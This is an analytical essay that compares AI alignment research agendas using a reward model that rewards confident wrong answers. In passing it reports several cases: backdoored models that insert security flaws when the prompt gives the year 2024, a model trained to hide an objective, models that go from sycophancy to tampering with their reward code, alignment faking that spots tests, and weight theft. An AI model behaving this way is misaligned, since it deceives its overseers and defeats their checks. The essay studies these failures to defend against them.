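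For the second group, Carlsmith proposes rehearsing the change. Suppose pressing a button would give an AI system more computing power, and developers want the system not to press it when it first meets fans of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. They can also keep fans of the Jets, the Patriots and the Bills out of training, then introduce each team's fans and see whether the system leaves the button alone on the first try. If it does, it will probably do the same with Dolphins fans. Progress means getting these first tries right. Carlsmith concedes, however, that the change to dangerous inputs may be unlike any that developers can rehearse.

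Bowkis and colleagues ask what could go wrong, apart from deliberate deception, if AI agents did alignment research. They classify tasks by how well people can grade them. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria for success, while fuzzy tasks do not. People can still grade some fuzzy tasks reliably, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. On others, such as deciding what an experiment on one model implies about the safety of the next, human judgment is systematically flawed.

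Training agents on human approval for these last tasks concentrates their errors where reviewers are least likely to notice them. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that developers must rely on generalization from easier tasks or on scalable oversight. Relying on generalization requires either a theory that predicts how agents will generalize or some way to grade their work on the hard task. Scalable oversight might provide that grading.

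Most of the projects Bowkis and colleagues propose use substitute tasks with known answers. Non-experts could supervise work that experts can grade. Agents could receive the notes and code from a research project completed after their training data ends and try to continue it. In another project, a red team would prompt an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers, and a blue team would look for them with AI help. They also suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies, scored by how well a second agent could predict the original conclusions from those studies alone.

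### One failure under five agendas

Suppose a reward model favours confident answers even when they are wrong. Its score is

w1 × (answer is correct) + w2 × (answer is confident),

with w1 = 0.5 and w2 = 1.5. A confident wrong answer scores 1.5 and a hesitant correct one scores 0.5, so the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that people will prefer the wrong answer 73% of the time.

Two sets of training data could produce these weights. In the first, every correct answer was confident and every wrong answer hesitant, and people chose the correct answer 88% of the time. These data require only that w1 + w2 = 2, and the weights ended at 0.5 and 1.5 because they started at −0.5 and 0.5. In the second, people also compared confident wrong answers with hesitant correct ones. They couldn't check the facts, so they chose the confident answer 73% of the time. This adds a second equation, w2 − w1 = 1,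 so the data determine both weights.

The reward is underspecified in the first case and misspecified in the second, but both cases produce the same reward model. Shah and colleagues describe a similar uncertainty about reward models that favour long answers. Raters may have rewarded informative answers that happened to be long, or they may have preferred length itself.

The table applies each agenda to the reward model that favours confidence.

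| Agenda | Projects to fund | Test | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt | Reward models of several sizes, trained on judgments from rushed and careful raters | How often each model prefers a confident wrong answer | A curve that predicts the rate for larger models |
| *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* | Proofs about which comparisons determine both weights, and about raters swayed by tone | Whether a different reward would fit unlimited data of the same type | A limit on how much a policy trained on the reward can lose |
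| Shah and colleagues | Debates that expose wrong answers; a search for prompts where confidence and correctness separate | Judges' accuracy; a red team's search for further failures | More accurate judges, and a red team that finds nothing |
| Carlsmith | Accurate grading on safe inputs; studies of what else a system learns when it earns reward for false confidence | Whole subjects kept out of training | Honest answers on the first try in those subjects |
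| Bowkis and colleagues | Oversight methods that help non-experts recognise wrong answers | Questions that only experts can grade; finished research projects | Non-experts reach the same verdicts as experts |

The agendas also imply different priorities. For Carlsmith, a wrong answer to an ordinary question is an evaluation failure on a safe input, and some such failures may be tolerable because a system that earns reward for bluffing won't necessarily try to seize power. For Bowkis and colleagues, the same fault could be catastrophic because the confident wrong answer might be an assessment that the next model is safe.

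Shah and colleagues would first ask whether the system "knows" that its answer is wrong. If it does, the case is one of their own examples of misalignment. If it lacked information available only in the outside world, they call the failure a mistake and recommend ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual deployment. Their idea of knowledge is very broad and includes biases that a system absorbed in training, so a policy that sounds certain because certainty earned reward would count as misaligned even if it did not know the right answer.

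Researchers can find out which remedy this reward model needs without agreeing on a classification scheme. For each of 100 questions with known answers, they could show the original raters a confident wrong answer and a hesitant correct one. If the raters choose the correct answer about 90 times, the training data lacked such pairs, and adding these raters' labels will correct the reward model. If they choose the confident wrong answer about 73 times, more of their labels will preserve the error, and the money should go to experts, critics or more time for each judgment.

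### Projects that several classifications support

Nearly every agenda recommends varied training or test data, but for different purposes. Shah and colleagues look for rare inputs that trigger harmful behaviour. Some of these are impossible to write down. For example, a deceptive system might behave badly only after seeing the factors of an enormous number, because nobody could produce those factors in a test. Developers might instead alter the system's internal activity so that it behaves as if it had seen the factors, and train it in that state. Steinhardt wants changes that the original training text doesn't cover, since models often cope well with those it does. Carlsmith's method needs some situations that developers never train on, because a situation used in training can no longer show how the system handles something new. Training and testing therefore compete for the same situations.

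Stress tests are almost as widely supported, and their results are useful under any classification. Shah and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained models to insert security flaws into code whenever the prompt gave the year as 2024. Further training to be helpful, honest and harmless didn't remove this behavior. In another test, a red team gave a model a hidden objective and trained the model not to reveal it. Several of the teams that examined the model found the objective, but the team without access to the training data failed.

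Researchers with different diagnoses also support interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. One reason to pursue it is that the impossibility theorem about dishonest reporters covers only feedback on what a system does. Shah and colleagues want to use it to check for deception before deployment, find the causes of failures and give human judges more information, and they expect it to help with either many of these tasks or none. Carlsmith needs it to detect faking and predict generalization. Skalse agrees that a mature form of it could provide guarantees but thinks it is advancing too slowly. They disagree about how soon interpretability will work, and classifying failures cannot resolve that question.

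Other projects make sense only under a particular diagnosis. Proofs about which comparisons determine a reward can't help an agent that learned to run to the right even though its reward was correct. Deliberately building models that scheme, so that researchers can study them, is worthwhile only if deception needs its own treatment. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish a flawed study from a flawed combination of sound studies, which is why they want oversight methods that account for correlated evidence. Sorting failures into outer and inner would not have led to this project, because every study in the combination might be correct.

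### Do labels misdirect effort?

In *Pop quiz*, Rohin Shah advised against sorting failures into outer and inner, yet he is also the first author of the DeepMind agenda, which pairs remedies with flawed and underspecified training signals. Such a pairing could waste effort on the reward model that favours confidence. A team that attributes the model's behaviour to flawed feedback might hire better raters. But if the training comparisons never set a confident wrong answer against a hesitant correct one, the better raters will judge the same comparisons in much the same way, and the weights will stay at 0.5 and 1.5.

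Some failures involve both incorrect rewards and bad generalization. Shah and colleagues cite an experiment in which models trained in environments that rewarded minor cheating, such as telling users what they wanted to hear, occasionally went on to alter the code that calculated their reward. The early rewards were wrong, and the models generalized from them to tampering. Teams working on feedback and teams working on generalization could each regard such a failure as the other's problem. Shah and colleagues accept that the causes may not be clearly separable, and for most of their example failures they list both a fault in the training inputs and a fault in what the model learned.

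Carlsmith argues for working on faking and ordinary generalization separately because they require different evidence. If a system isn't trying to mislead anyone, its behaviour with Jets fans is good evidence of how it will behave with Dolphins fans. But if it is, a hundred successful tests may show only that it recognises tests. Developers therefore have to deal with faking before they can trust experiments on ordinary generalization. They also have less room for error with faking, since a system that is already planning to misbehave on dangerous inputs will do so at the first opportunity. Carlsmith's later essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) still treats the two as separate problems.

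The agenda of Bowkis and colleagues illustrates another benefit of separation. By assuming that no agent is scheming, they can show that honest agents could still produce a misleading safety assessment, so solving deception would not be enough.

Carlsmith's case is persuasive because a test result means something different if the system is faking. The distinction between flawed and underspecified feedback is less useful for dividing staff, since the same 100 questions can reveal both faults and the team that asks them needs to be able to fix either. The team should therefore diagnose a failure before choosing a remedy, and it still needs the distinction to do so. Both sides rely on arguments and examples, and none of the agendas compares what research groups achieved under different classifications.

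### Classifications that carry an argument

One way to test whether a classification matters to a research agenda is to move a problem into another category and see which projects change. If people could reliably grade safety assessments, ordinary human feedback would be enough, and Bowkis and colleagues would have much less reason to pursue generalization or scalable oversight. A critic can therefore challenge their conclusion by testing how well people grade these assessments.

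Skalse's agenda depends much more on using reward functions to express goals than on the label "outer alignment". If researchers expressed goals another way, they would approach every later question differently. The theorems would be the same without the label.

Carlsmith calls the four steps a "structured decomposition" and isn't sure they count as a plan. He also notes that three steps would be enough if developers aimed directly for harmless behaviour instead of obedience to instructions. Separating faking from other failures of generalization is the part that supports an argument, because it determines the order of the work.

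Shah and colleagues at DeepMind divide severe risks into four broad areas (misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks), mainly to group risks with similar remedies. The good match between areas and remedies is therefore no evidence that the division is correct. They say it is "not a categorization", because the areas overlap and leave gaps. For example, a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help it steal its own weights involves both misalignment and misuse. They selected projects largely for other reasons, such as existing empirical support and whether developers could apply them quickly if powerful AI arrived by 2030. Reclassifying the reward model that favours confidence from specification gaming to goal misgeneralization would shift the emphasis towards new training prompts, but their agenda would still include better judges to label the answers.
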